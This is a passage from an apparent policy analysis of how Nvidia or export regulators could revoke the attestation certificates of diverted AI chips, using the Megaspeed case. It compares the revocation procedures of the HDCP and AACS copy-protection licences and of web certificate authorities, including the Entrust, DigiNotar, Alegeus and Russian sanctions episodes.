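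These events do not prove that Nvidia caused the pause. Companies that receive a request for records often have their lawyers contact investigators. The Justice Department, which was running the criminal case, might also have wanted to keep two teams from questioning the same witnesses. Still, a vendor that can appeal to the head of an agency about an investigation into its own customer has an advantage that Megaspeed and its competitors presumably lacked.

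Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry in late November 2026 into how much influence Nvidia had over the Commerce investigation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen accused Jensen Huang of having a "cozy, backscratching relation" with President Trump. Huang confirmed that he had donated $25 million towards a White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida estate. This is evidence that Huang had access to Trump, but not that he made any request about Megaspeed.

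Senators also pressed him on an alleged personal conflict of interest. He acknowledged a past relationship with Alice Huang, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. He denied giving her confidential information and said he did not believe she was a spy. China has called the spying allegation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators reached no conclusion about it. Jensen Huang testified that Teter made the no-sell decision and that he himself learned of it only later.

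Singapore ran its own investigation. Its authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, RedState reports, and two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. If they are right, Singapore could search Megaspeed's offices but lacked some of the records it needed, which were held by American agencies with no police powers in Singapore.

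### A listing based on risk

BIS finally added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, through a rule numbered Federal Register document 2026-23999. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang the same day, 11 days after he had resigned. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply the listed companies. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the rule took effect immediately, with a 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

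BIS based the rule on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The agency did not find that diversion had happened, and it did not need to, because the standard also covers future risk. BIS must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has been involved in harmful activity, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

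This evidentiary standard suits revocation much less well than it suits a restriction on future sales, where the question is whether to trust a buyer with more chips. An official might have good reason to distrust Megaspeed but no idea whether a particular H100 had left its rack. If BIS could order revocations under the same test, it could revoke the identity of every chip Megaspeed owned without locating any of them.

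The listing also shows how hard it is to direct a revocation order at the right owner. BIS gave PT Megaspeed International an address in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry says only two of the seven companies are Malaysian, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. An exporter can deal with this confusion by refusing to ship to anyone with a similar name, but a certificate authority that was equally cautious would revoke the identities of other companies' chips.

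Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues. Apex's position differs from Megaspeed's because the agreements that Reuters saw gave Apex computing power in overseas data centres, not ownership of the hardware. A customer could misuse rented chips without being able to ship them to China.

BIS might have evidence that Apex did more than rent, but it hasn't published the facts behind the entry. It could also list Apex without first giving it notice or a chance to comment. Apex therefore has to dispute a prediction about its future conduct without knowing, at least from the public record, what the prediction is based on.

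### McGuire's complaint about foreign-made chips

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, criticised the rule for a different reason. The Entity List applies to items that fall under US export regulations, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. When Commerce previously blacklisted Chinese companies over their access to advanced AI chips, it added a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS gave none of the seven companies that designation, so McGuire concluded that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors.

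BIS disagrees. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports the agency. A separate US rule already covers advanced accelerators worldwide, including foreign-made ones, so Megaspeed's suppliers would need a licence anyway, and the listing makes a refusal likely.

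BIS seems to have the better argument about the most powerful accelerators. McGuire's complaint matters more for weaker chips that the advanced-computing rule doesn't cover, because a supplier might still be able to sell those to Megaspeed from abroad. He suggested that BIS either overlooked the footnote or omitted it deliberately to narrow the restrictions.

The place of manufacture would matter much less for a revocation order, which would go to Nvidia in California wherever the chip came from.

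### "No proof" and two readings of the dates

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips to China. He accepted that somebody was smuggling them. He said Nvidia's supply chain was complicated and the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

Senators reminded Jensen Huang that in November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said he had lied to the public and to investors. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

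Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before that interview because it could not see inside all the boxes. A customer who blocks an inspection prevents the vendor from finding proof. Its chief executive's public statement that Nvidia had found nothing could therefore be literally true, but it would have misled an investor who heard nothing else.

HeadTopics cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese firms linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai, according to filings with Chinese regulators. No court has tested the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang said Nvidia was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips.

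The dates can support giving the power to the vendor. Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 because of a few unopened boxes, giving up a customer worth billions. The agency's legal standard required only a significant risk, but the agency didn't use it until November 2026. The departments' chronology mentions no new evidence in between. The visible change was in political pressure, including a proposal from Senator Pete Ricketts to force a decision on the listing within 30 days.

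But the chronology also suggests that Nvidia needed government pressure to act. It acted within about a month of receiving the government's request for records, after its chief executive had known about the investigations for at least five months. Jensen Huang's account of the boxes doesn't rule this out, since Nvidia may have looked harder at Megaspeed's shipments because Commerce was asking about them.

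The second reading seems to explain more convincingly why Nvidia acted when it did. Nvidia could move quickly once somebody with the power to punish it had shown an interest. That supports letting an agency start the process, but not necessarily letting it make the final decision, since Commerce took so long to make its own.

It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the decision. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang had described Teter as responsible for export-control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

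### The chips already in the racks

Neither Nvidia's no-sell decision nor the Entity List rule applied to the hardware Megaspeed already had. Nvidia's decision covered only future sales. The BIS listing restricts what suppliers may send to the seven companies from now on, which may eventually make spare parts hard to get, but it does not take away their property or require anyone to switch off a server.

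The four biggest orders for H100 and H200 servers in the Reuters records total 6,516 machines. At the usual eight GPUs each, that makes about 52,000 GPUs, if Aivres delivered them all. The GPUs could have kept running, and kept attesting as genuine, after both decisions.

Revoking these chips' certificates, the obvious way to extend either decision to them, would have caused two immediate problems. For servers that went through Aivres, Nvidia might have had to match its own sales records with those of a supplier it no longer trusted. Any tenant that checked certificates would also have seen a security warning on hardware that no one has proved was in the wrong country.

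Location checks would not have resolved the worry about Alibaba either. A GPU in a Malaysian data centre would correctly report that it was in Malaysia while a customer in China used it over the internet. BIS addressed that problem in a separate rule in November 2026, which requires licences for some chips when suppliers know that a data centre will provide computing power to certain foreign companies, as MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports. The rule controls exports and transfers of chips, so it too has much less effect on machines already installed.

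Malaysia has come closest to dealing with the installed chips. NextShark reports that the government will tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. A data centre can comply by disconnecting a server, which requires no signing key and works whether or not the server supports attestation. The instruction would apply only in Malaysia, so any Megaspeed servers in Indonesia or Thailand would stay online unless governments or data-centre operators there took similar steps.

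## Copy-protection licences: device revocation by written contract

Nvidia and BIS both cut off Megaspeed's future supply, but neither used any procedure for the chips Megaspeed already owned. More than two decades ago, the film and electronics industries wrote a procedure for locking out disc players, televisions and other video devices already sold to customers. Studios wanted to lock out a device if pirates extracted its secret keys, and manufacturers wanted assurance that nobody would lock out their products without good reason. The resulting licences limit the grounds for revocation, and at least two let a manufacturer take a dispute to an arbitrator.

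Three copy-protection systems use licences of this kind:

- *DTCP* (Digital Transmission Content Protection) protects video moving between devices on a home network. Five companies created DTLA, the body that licenses it, according to DTLA's *Networking Content in Your Digital Home*.
- *HDCP* (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) protects video on the cable between a player and a screen. Its licensor, Digital Content Protection, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel.
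- *AACS* (Advanced Access Content System) encrypts Blu-ray discs. The founders of its licensing body, AACS LA, include two film companies, Disney and Warner Bros., and six technology companies, among them Sony and Toshiba.

None of the three relies on a command telling a device to stop. For HDCP, Digital Content Protection supplies a list of revoked identifiers, which studios must include with new discs and broadcasts, as Cablefax's *the high def security crack* explains. A player that has received the list can refuse to send protected video to a listed television. The HDCP licence does not require the player to refuse, but licences for other technologies in the same player may.

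An AACS disc carries an encrypted block of data that a player opens with its own keys. To revoke those keys, AACS LA issues future discs with a new block that the keys cannot open. The keys still work on older discs. Lockouts in both systems therefore spread only as people buy or watch new films, whereas Nvidia's certificate service could report a revocation within about a day.

### The listed grounds

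Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows revocation on three grounds:

1. The same set of keys has turned up in more than one device.
2. Someone has lost, stolen, intercepted, misdirected or published the keys, or disclosed them in breach of a licence.
3. The US National Security Agency (NSA), a court order or another competent government authority requires the revocation.

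AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) contains versions of all three. It also permits revocation if somebody has used a particular device to extract secret keys, if a manufacturer consents, if a component containing keys went missing in delivery, or if somebody is about to expose the keys.

The last of these resembles the BIS test of a "significant risk" but is much more demanding. To act on a design flaw, AACS LA needs a confirmed vulnerability, a concrete attack it can demonstrate, and reasonable grounds to expect an imminent attack. The manufacturer gets ten days to rebut the claim before the formal process starts. If the dispute reaches an arbitrator, AACS LA must also show that the flaw violates its product rules.

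Neither licence allows revocation just because a manufacturer breaches the contract. The HDCP licence requires manufacturers to obey US export controls, but if one shipped televisions to a forbidden country, Digital Content Protection could not revoke the televisions' keys for that breach alone. It would need a leaked or cloned key, or an order from a government or court.

### When the government gives the order

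Neither licence gives a reason for naming the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, but it may be because the agency helps the US government review exports of encryption products. DTCP seems to have a similar provision. Law Insider's *Notice of Revocation*, part of an online collection of contract clauses, includes a term that lets DTLA act without the manufacturer's consent when it is "required to Revoke", which matches the wording of the HDCP clause on government orders.

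The HDCP and AACS clauses prevent a manufacturer from claiming that the licensor broke the contract by obeying an official instruction to revoke, but they give the NSA no new legal power. HDCP's licensor must be "required" to revoke, while AACS LA need only be "directed" to. An official's letter with no legal force might therefore satisfy the AACS clause but not the HDCP one. Neither clause limits "competent government authority" to the United States, so another country's ministry might qualify if it had jurisdiction over the licensor.

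AACS LA has no duty to consult the manufacturer when it receives such a government order, and arbitration does not apply. HDCP's procedure makes no exception for government orders, so a manufacturer could in theory ask an arbitrator whether the licensor was obliged to comply. But the arbitrator could decide only whether the order was genuine and binding, not whether the agency had good evidence.

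If Nvidia copied the AACS clause into its sales contracts, a BIS order would bypass every safeguard the contract gave the owner. That might be acceptable if the agency or a judge had already heard the owner, but under a process like the one BIS uses for the Entity List, neither would have done so before the order.

### From accusation to arbitration

Without a government order, the accuser has to persuade the manufacturer or an arbitrator:

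| Stage | HDCP | AACS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can seek revocation | The licensor, qualifying studios, and a manufacturer for its own keys | AACS LA, qualifying studios and qualifying manufacturers |
| Time to object | 15 business days | 15 days, then 10 more after a second notice |
| Form of objection | Sworn statement | Sworn statement |
| Decision-maker | One arbitrator, based in Portland, Oregon | One arbitrator in New York |
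| Burden and standard of proof | On the accuser, by a preponderance of the evidence | The same |
| Target for a decision | One month after other interested parties have had time to join | One month |

A preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely true than not. DTCP also requires notice, but DTLA can shorten the notice period when it thinks circumstances warrant. A manufacturer that wants its own device's certificate revoked must provide a sworn statement detailed enough for DTLA to decide from that document alone, according to Law Insider's *Request for Revocation*.

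The AACS agreement lets studios and manufacturers, whose interests conflict, check each other. A studio that wants a key revoked must submit its evidence under oath. AACS LA must pass this evidence on to the manufacturer unless its members unanimously find it inadequate on its face, so the electronics companies among them can't block a complaint on their own. The studio's complaint isn't enough to revoke the key, and if the manufacturer objects, the two argue the case before an arbitrator.

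Manufacturers still have a financial reason not to contest revocation. One that failed to fix a serious breach of the security rules could owe AACS LA $8 million. If the breach led to revocation, accepting it without arbitration would halve that amount. AACS LA can also suspend new key orders from a manufacturer that ignores the first notice. An accelerator vendor could similarly pause new deliveries while a customer explained where its existing chips were.

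HDCP's revocation procedure could take about four months if everyone used all the time allowed, including 15 days for the licensor to respond to an objection and then 30 days for the parties to begin arbitration. A smuggler could do a lot of AI training in that time. Web certificate authorities, by comparison, must sometimes revoke a certificate within 24 hours. For emergencies, the HDCP licence lets the licensor or a studio ask a court for a temporary revocation. They must show that delay would cause substantial and imminent harm and that they are likely to win the arbitration.

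### Who pays for a mistake

Under AACS, the losing side pays the arbitration costs. Under HDCP, the parties normally split them, but a party that wins by clear and convincing evidence can recover its costs and legal fees up to $1 million. The arbitrator cannot award legal fees against HDCP's licensor, an Intel subsidiary.

The HDCP licence offers very little compensation for a wrongful revocation. If the licensor obtains a temporary revocation from a court and then loses the arbitration, it can either reverse the revocation or pay for each device, at $25 or its market value, whichever is lower. Its total liability cannot exceed the manufacturer's annual licence fee, currently $15,000, which would cover 600 devices at $25 each.

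In the invented case of the 600 silent chips in Singapore, the owner could recover at most $15,000 for $18 million of hardware. If the licensor chose to reverse the revocation instead of paying, the owner would get its certificates back but no money for the months without them. If each chip earns $2 an hour from customers who insist on a valid certificate, four months of revocation would cost the owner about $3.5 million.

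The cap is easier to defend for a television, because its owner can usually buy another one and still watch unprotected video on the old one. An accelerator owner may have loans to repay and contracts that require attestation. A fair accelerator contract would need to base compensation on lost income, probably with insurance or a bond to ensure that the accuser could pay. Similarly, HDCP already requires a manufacturer that requests revocation of its own keys to cover the licensor's resulting costs, and the manufacturer may have to provide security in advance.

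### The software players of 2007

In early 2007, hackers extracted AACS keys from disc-playing software for personal computers, including WinDVD, and published them. In April, AACS LA announced that it had revoked the affected keys in cooperation with the manufacturers. Users had to install an update with new keys to play new discs.

The revocation inconvenienced many innocent users, because copies of a program shared keys, and it didn't keep the hackers out for long. In May they reportedly obtained the key for the new discs from a preview copy of *The Matrix* trilogy, about a week before the discs reached shops.

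Revoking one certificate could affect thousands of devices if they share keys. For example, a DTCP fee option in Law Insider's *Unique Device Certificates Sample Clauses* lets a manufacturer use up to four common sets of keys across up to 20,000 units. AACS LA now limits this risk by retiring shared keys automatically after about 17 months. If it needs to revoke one sooner, the manufacturer gets 90 days to try to replace it in customers' devices.

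Each Nvidia GPU has its own key, which is fused into the chip and can't be changed. Nvidia therefore could not fix a mistaken revocation by sending the owner a new key. But if the only accusation was diversion, the original key would still be secret, and Nvidia could lift a hold or sign a new certificate for the same key.

### Cloning can be tested, diversion has to be investigated

A specialist can show that two devices contain the same keys, or that a key published online opens a disc. Neither test depends on who owns the equipment or which country it is in, which is a large part of why one arbitrator can hope to settle a dispute within a month.

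Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that HDCP relies on a single master key that only its central authority should know. It became public in 2010, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Because the master key generates the keys of individual devices, anyone who has it can copy a television's keys without touching the television. Duplicate keys would still prove cloning, but they would no longer show that the television's manufacturer or owner had been careless.

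Diversion takes more kinds of evidence to prove than a leaked key. An arbitrator would need to know where a chip was, who controlled it, what its export licence allowed and perhaps who was using it over the internet. Sales records might establish some of this, but the rest could depend on a foreign company's honesty. Diversion, unlike a key leak, can also be remedied, because a smuggled chip can return to its approved data centre or its owner can obtain a licence. That is another reason to prefer a hold to a permanent revocation when the accusation is diversion.

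Cloning could still help expose some smugglers. If an owner copied a chip's key to a second chip to fool location checks, and both chips attested to Nvidia, the company would have technical proof of the copying and could revoke the certificate on ordinary security grounds. A smuggler could avoid this by keeping the original chip offline.

The AACS rule on missing deliveries comes closest to a rule on diversion. A manufacturer that ships components containing secret keys must use reasonable business practices to check that they reach an authorised customer, and must promptly report any that don't. AACS LA then revokes the components' keys as soon as possible, without a hearing. A manufacturer can be liable for $8 million if it sends such components to an unauthorised recipient, but it escapes that liability if it reports the failed delivery, so it has a strong financial incentive to report.

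A similar rule would suit accelerators stolen on the way to a customer, since the seller would have the shipping records and little reason to lie about the loss. It would not have resolved the suspicions about Megaspeed, because it would not require a report when a buyer receives the chips and then sends them elsewhere.

### Someone to object on the owner's behalf

In the video industry, the licensor and the manufacturer are usually different companies. If a studio wants Sony's televisions locked out, Sony has the money, technical knowledge and commercial motive to contest this. The televisions' owners have no right to notice or arbitration under the licence, so they depend on Sony to protect them.

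Nvidia both makes the GPU and controls its certificate, so if it adopted one of these licences unchanged, it would hold the right to object to its own revocations. An accelerator contract would have to give that right to the chip's owner, including an owner who bought it second-hand. The seller might also have to tell Nvidia about each resale, because Nvidia could not otherwise know whom to notify.

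The HDCP licence is the more useful model here because Intel owns the licensor, Digital Content Protection, outright, much as Nvidia controls its own certificates. The licensor still agreed not to revoke a key over a manufacturer's objection unless an arbitrator or court had found against the manufacturer. The licence also barred manufacturers from using HDCP keys to collect information about individuals or devices. The same limit on Nvidia in an accelerator contract would stop it from using a chip's identity to study a customer's business, though the contract would need an exception for location checks.

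## Web certificates: revocation rules, customer pressure and sanctions

Under the HDCP licence, a manufacturer can delay a revocation for months while an arbitrator hears its objection. By contrast, companies that issue website certificates must revoke them within a day of having evidence of certain faults, and the customer gets no hearing.

A website certificate lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached a server belonging to whoever controls the domain name. Many competing certificate authorities issue them. The makers of the main browsers and operating systems each keep a list of authorities they trust, called a root store, and their software shows a security warning when a site's certificate comes from an authority not on the list. A certificate authority earns its money from websites but can't stay in business unless browser makers trust it.

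### The Baseline Requirements

Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules in an association, the CA/Browser Forum. Its main rulebook, *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2025), includes a section on when an authority must revoke a customer's certificate. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) rewrote that section through a ballot proposed by Wayne Thayer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

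The grounds that require revocation within 24 hours include:

1. The customer asks for it in writing.
2. The customer reports that nobody authorised the original request, and doesn't approve it afterwards.
3. The authority obtains evidence that the private key is compromised, which under the 2018 ballot means that an unauthorised person has learned it or had access to it.
4. The authority obtains evidence that its check of who controls the domain name is unreliable.

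For less urgent problems the limit is five days. DigiCert (2020), one of the largest certificate authorities, counted 11 such problems, including evidence of misuse and inaccurate information in the certificate. Authorities get seven days to revoke an intermediate certificate, which they use to sign other certificates, presumably because revoking it also invalidates the certificates it signed. The limits are the same whether a fault affects one certificate or thousands. InfoGuard's *Certificate Revocation* describes the 24-hour and five-day rules as current.

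The words "obtains evidence" set a low bar, because the Requirements don't specify how strong the evidence must be. They also don't oblige the authority to give the customer notice. That is reasonable for a leaked key, because anyone holding the key can prove it in minutes and the customer can get a new certificate with a new key. The same rule would work badly for the 600 silent chips in Singapore, because a rumour could count as evidence and the owner can't replace a chip's key.

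The rules also leave room for argument about when the 24 hours begin. DigiCert filed its first notice of a fault at 02:17 UTC on 29 July 2024, according to an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley, 2024). It started its 24-hour clock only after it had identified the affected certificates and emailed the customers, which took about 20 hours. A commenter objected that a certificate authority counting this way could gain time by taking longer to find the last affected certificate.

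Certificate authorities do not have to revoke certificates with very short lives, since these soon expire anyway. An accelerator vendor could likewise sign certificates that last a few days and decline to renew them, which would give it the same control over owners as offline licensing.

### Google drops Entrust

The Requirements contain no penalties. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert wrote in the discussion under Rowley's report that only the browser makers can enforce the Requirements, which they do by removing an authority from their root stores.

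Google acted against Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, in 2024. Entrust had been having technical problems with Mozilla and other root stores since 2020, according to *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024). Many of its failures were late revocations, as the blog post *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes. Authorities usually revoke late because their customers want more time, and that may well be what happened at Entrust, but Google did not need to establish a motive.

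Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (27 June 2024) announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificates issued by Entrust from November 2024 onwards. Chrome's security team blamed "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress over six years. Existing certificates would keep working, so most of the penalty fell on Entrust's future sales, and its customers had time to find another supplier.

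Chrome did not decide individual revocations for DigiCert the following month either. When DigiCert asked for its view on delaying, Chrome's representatives replied that they had no authority to grant exceptions, and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks but would have to explain any delay publicly. They added that one late revocation would not by itself lead to punishment, because Chrome looks at the wider context.

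This division of labour is useful. The issuer, which has the records, makes each decision, and an outsider judges its conduct over several years and can end its business. The public reports also matter because anybody can question them, including competitors. In the DigiCert discussion, an employee of the rival authority Sectigo asked some of the hardest questions.

Google issues certificates itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of other issuers. But Chrome's users want protection from impostors, and Google doesn't depend on Entrust's customers for income as Entrust does. Google's commercial interest therefore favours prompt revocation, which offsets the issuer's interest in waiting.

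### DigiNotar and the Dutch state

The browser makers were much less patient with DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that an intruder broke into in 2011. The intruder forged certificates for google.com and other domains, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that 300,000 Iranian email accounts were compromised. DigiNotar was slow to disclose the break-in, and Dutch prosecutors looked into possible criminal negligence.

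Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed DigiNotar's root certificates from their products. The removal protected visitors around the world, but it also threatened Dutch public services, because the government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites.

The Dutch government at first continued to trust DigiNotar, but withdrew that trust on 3 September after a security audit could not rule out forged certificates in the government's own system. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it also took over operational management of all DigiNotar's certificates so that it could switch suppliers in an orderly way. DigiNotar's board gave a power of attorney to a director acting for the state. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, later revoked DigiNotar's accreditation, and the company went bankrupt that month.

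Browser makers could make DigiNotar's certificates worthless, but they needed the Dutch state to take control of the signing systems and run the company while Dutch agencies replaced their certificates. The state also needed the browser makers, because it could not make browsers in Iran reject a forged certificate.

The Dutch government was able to step in because the company was Dutch, its board cooperated and the state was a major customer. If an intruder stole Nvidia's signing keys, the US government could probably do something similar, but Singapore or Malaysia could not, even if most of the affected GPUs were in their data centres.

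### Who could do this to Nvidia

Nobody appears to have the power over accelerator certificates that browser makers have over web certificates. Nvidia controls both the root certificate and the status service, and BIS can punish the company for breaking export law but not for handling certificates unfairly.

A group of large cloud companies could not credibly threaten to stop accepting Nvidia's root certificate, because they would lose their only standard way of checking hardware they had already bought. Websites that leave Entrust can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, but no other company issues certificates that current verifiers accept for an Nvidia GPU. Threatening to buy AMD's accelerators next time would be more credible, but would take longer to have an effect.

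Issuers can abuse the power to revoke. Hollebeek opposed letting certificate authorities revoke without a reason, because some had tried to use revocation to hold on to customers. Those authorities at least had browser makers watching them, and their customers could eventually leave.

Public incident reports would be easier to copy than the browser makers' sanction. Nvidia could publish the date of and reason for every revocation for diversion, how long the owner had to respond, and whether Nvidia later restored the certificate, without naming the owner. Large buyers could make this a condition of their orders. They would still need someone who could act on a bad record, and the nearest equivalent to a browser maker is probably a regulator that can fine Nvidia for wrongful revocations.

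### Alegeus gets a court order

A certificate issuer that follows the rules may still be taken to court. A month after Google's announcement about Entrust, DigiCert found a mistake in how it had checked that some customers controlled their domains. These customers had placed a random value in their domain's public records, but DigiCert's system had left out the underscore that the rules required in front of it. The flaw might have let somebody obtain a certificate for a domain they didn't control. It affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to heise's *DigiCert*.

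DigiCert told the customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours. Alegeus Technologies, which runs payment systems for employee health benefits, said it could not replace its certificates that quickly. It had to coordinate with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more notice.

On 30 July 2024 Alegeus sued DigiCert for breach of contract in the federal court in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that freezes a situation until the court can hold a hearing. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a meeting in Tokyo, sets out the four things an applicant must show and what Alegeus said about each:

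| Test | Alegeus's argument |
|---|---|
| Likely irreparable harm | People would lose access to healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation |
| Likely success in the lawsuit | DigiCert had promised valid certificates and supplied faulty ones |
| Balance of hardship | Millions of people would suffer, while DigiCert, which had caused the problem, would lose nothing by waiting |
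| Public interest | Consumers would be harmed, and a seven-day delay hardly mattered |

The judge heard only Alegeus's side. DigiCert's lawyers say the court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus applied, and it came less than four hours before DigiCert's deadline. The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates for Alegeus's websites for seven days or until the court could schedule a hearing, whichever came first.

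The judge also saw an incomplete set of contracts. Alegeus submitted its main services agreement with DigiCert but not the terms of use, in which DigiCert reserves the right to revoke. The main agreement had an entire-agreement clause and no relevant mention of revocation. DigiCert maintains that the main agreement incorporates the terms of use, but an early participant in the Mozilla mailing-list discussion that Ladd (2024) began in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* thought the missing terms explained the order. A vendor that wants to revoke certificates for diversion should state that right clearly in the contract a judge is most likely to read.

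Within an hour of the order, DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone from 24 hours to 120. The order was probably not the only cause, since operators of critical infrastructure had also been asking for more time and DigiCert had been discussing their problems with browser makers all day. It had at first offered the delay only in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed to qualify that its staff couldn't review the claims. On 1 August it extended the delay to all customers who had not finished replacing their certificates.

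Alegeus and DigiCert reached a preliminary agreement the same day, and DigiCert worked to renew Alegeus's certificates. They jointly asked the court to lift the order, which it did on 3 August, and DigiCert finished revoking the 83,267 certificates that day. The court decided only that Alegeus deserved protection for a few days, and because the companies settled, no judge ruled on the contract. heise therefore went too far in suggesting that the court had treated a technical revocation as a breach of contract.

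Some certificate specialists found the episode alarming. The CA/Browser Forum slides suggest requiring certificate authorities to oppose such orders and publishing the names of customers who obtain them. In the discussion under Rowley's report, one commenter suggested revoking first and telling customers afterwards, and another raised the possibility of a deadline too short for anyone to get to court. DigiCert replied that it could not disobey a court and doubted that a contract could take away a customer's right to go to court.

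Website security partly supports those proposals, because a faulty certificate endangers visitors who have no part in the contract and a replacement costs the customer little. Neither reason applies to a GPU wrongly reported to have left Singapore. Its owner can't get a new identity elsewhere, and its tenants face no greater risk of attack while a judge considers the evidence. A rule designed to force revocation before a court can act would remove the owner's best protection against a mistake.

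The speed of the order would also help a smuggler. Nobody in the Utah court spoke for the people visiting Alegeus's websites, and BIS could likewise be absent from a dispute between Nvidia and a chip's owner. Nvidia might not resist the order very hard if it wanted to keep the customer. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring whoever applies for an order to notify BIS as well as Nvidia.

### Sanctioned Russian sites in 2022

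DigiCert's standard subscriber agreement also lets it revoke a certificate if a government adds the customer to a list of prohibited persons, or if the customer operates from a destination that US law prohibits. The Alegeus dispute did not test this ground for revocation. A diversion clause for accelerators would be similar.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments imposed sanctions on many Russian banks and companies. Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues (2022), in *Where .ru?*, identified 107 website domains on the US and UK sanctions lists and counted the certificates that authorities had issued and revoked for them between January and mid-May:

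| Certificate authority | Issued for sanctioned domains | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 308 | 308 (100%) |
| Sectigo | 164 | 164 (100%) |
| GlobalSign | 905 | 23 (2.5%) |
| ZeroSSL | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Let's Encrypt | About 16,000 | 196 (1.2%) |

DigiCert revoked everything and Let's Encrypt almost nothing, although both are American and subject to the same sanctions law. Some of Let's Encrypt's few revocations may have come from the sites themselves, as they tried out different suppliers. A company that has to interpret sanctions alone may decide it is safest to drop every customer on the list, and those customers have little chance of learning whether the law required it.

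Certificate authorities also dropped customers more readily than they took them back. In April 2022 the US Treasury licensed a range of internet services for Russia, but Jonker and colleagues found no clear change afterwards in how authorities issued certificates. An accelerator vendor that revoked a customer's chips under political pressure might also be slow to reinstate them when the pressure eased.

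Ukraine had made a much broader request on 1 March 2022, when it asked ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains and support revoking all certificates under them. ICANN refused, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group. The revocations that did happen were decisions by individual companies.

Within weeks, after DigiCert revoked the certificate of VTB, a large state-controlled bank, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development set up a national certificate authority whose root certificate Russian browsers would trust. By mid-May, Jonker and colleagues found only 170 of its certificates in use, 36 of them on sanctioned domains. No major foreign browser accepted them, and most sites had an easier alternative. Let's Encrypt was issuing more than 99% of new certificates for Russian domains, and Russia's biggest domain registrar was recommending GlobalSign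 to firms in sanctioned industries.

### Four suppliers in two months

GlobalSign is Japanese-owned but registered in Belgium, so EU sanctions apply to it. On 13 June 2026 it began revoking certificates it had issued to sanctioned Russian companies. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) reports that the first wave covered an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 domains and that a second covered 310 domains at 44 companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

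GlobalSign's Russian office said that a new CA/Browser Forum rule had made checks against sanctions lists compulsory from 4 May. The Russian technology news site OpenNET disputes this in *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026). It traces the relevant clauses back to at least 2022 and says the May version left them unchanged. The clauses cover a type of certificate that names the company as well as the domain, and require an authority to refuse one to anyone on its own country's sanctions lists. OpenNET suggests that GlobalSign had previously relied on an exemption for internet security, until its lawyers or a regulator took a stricter view.

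If OpenNET is right, GlobalSign presented a legal judgment as an industry rule that left it no choice. Nvidia could be tempted to do the same with an unpopular revocation. An owner who didn't know whether Nvidia, BIS or an industry rule was responsible would find it much harder to appeal, so any revocation notice should state who made the decision and on what legal basis.

The banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic certificate authority. According to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026), HARICA refused to revoke their certificates, which confirmed only control of a domain and did not name a company. HARICA argued that it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July, Greece's supervisor for such services appeared to confirm that the certificates had been revoked, and it referred the case to the country's financial sanctions unit.

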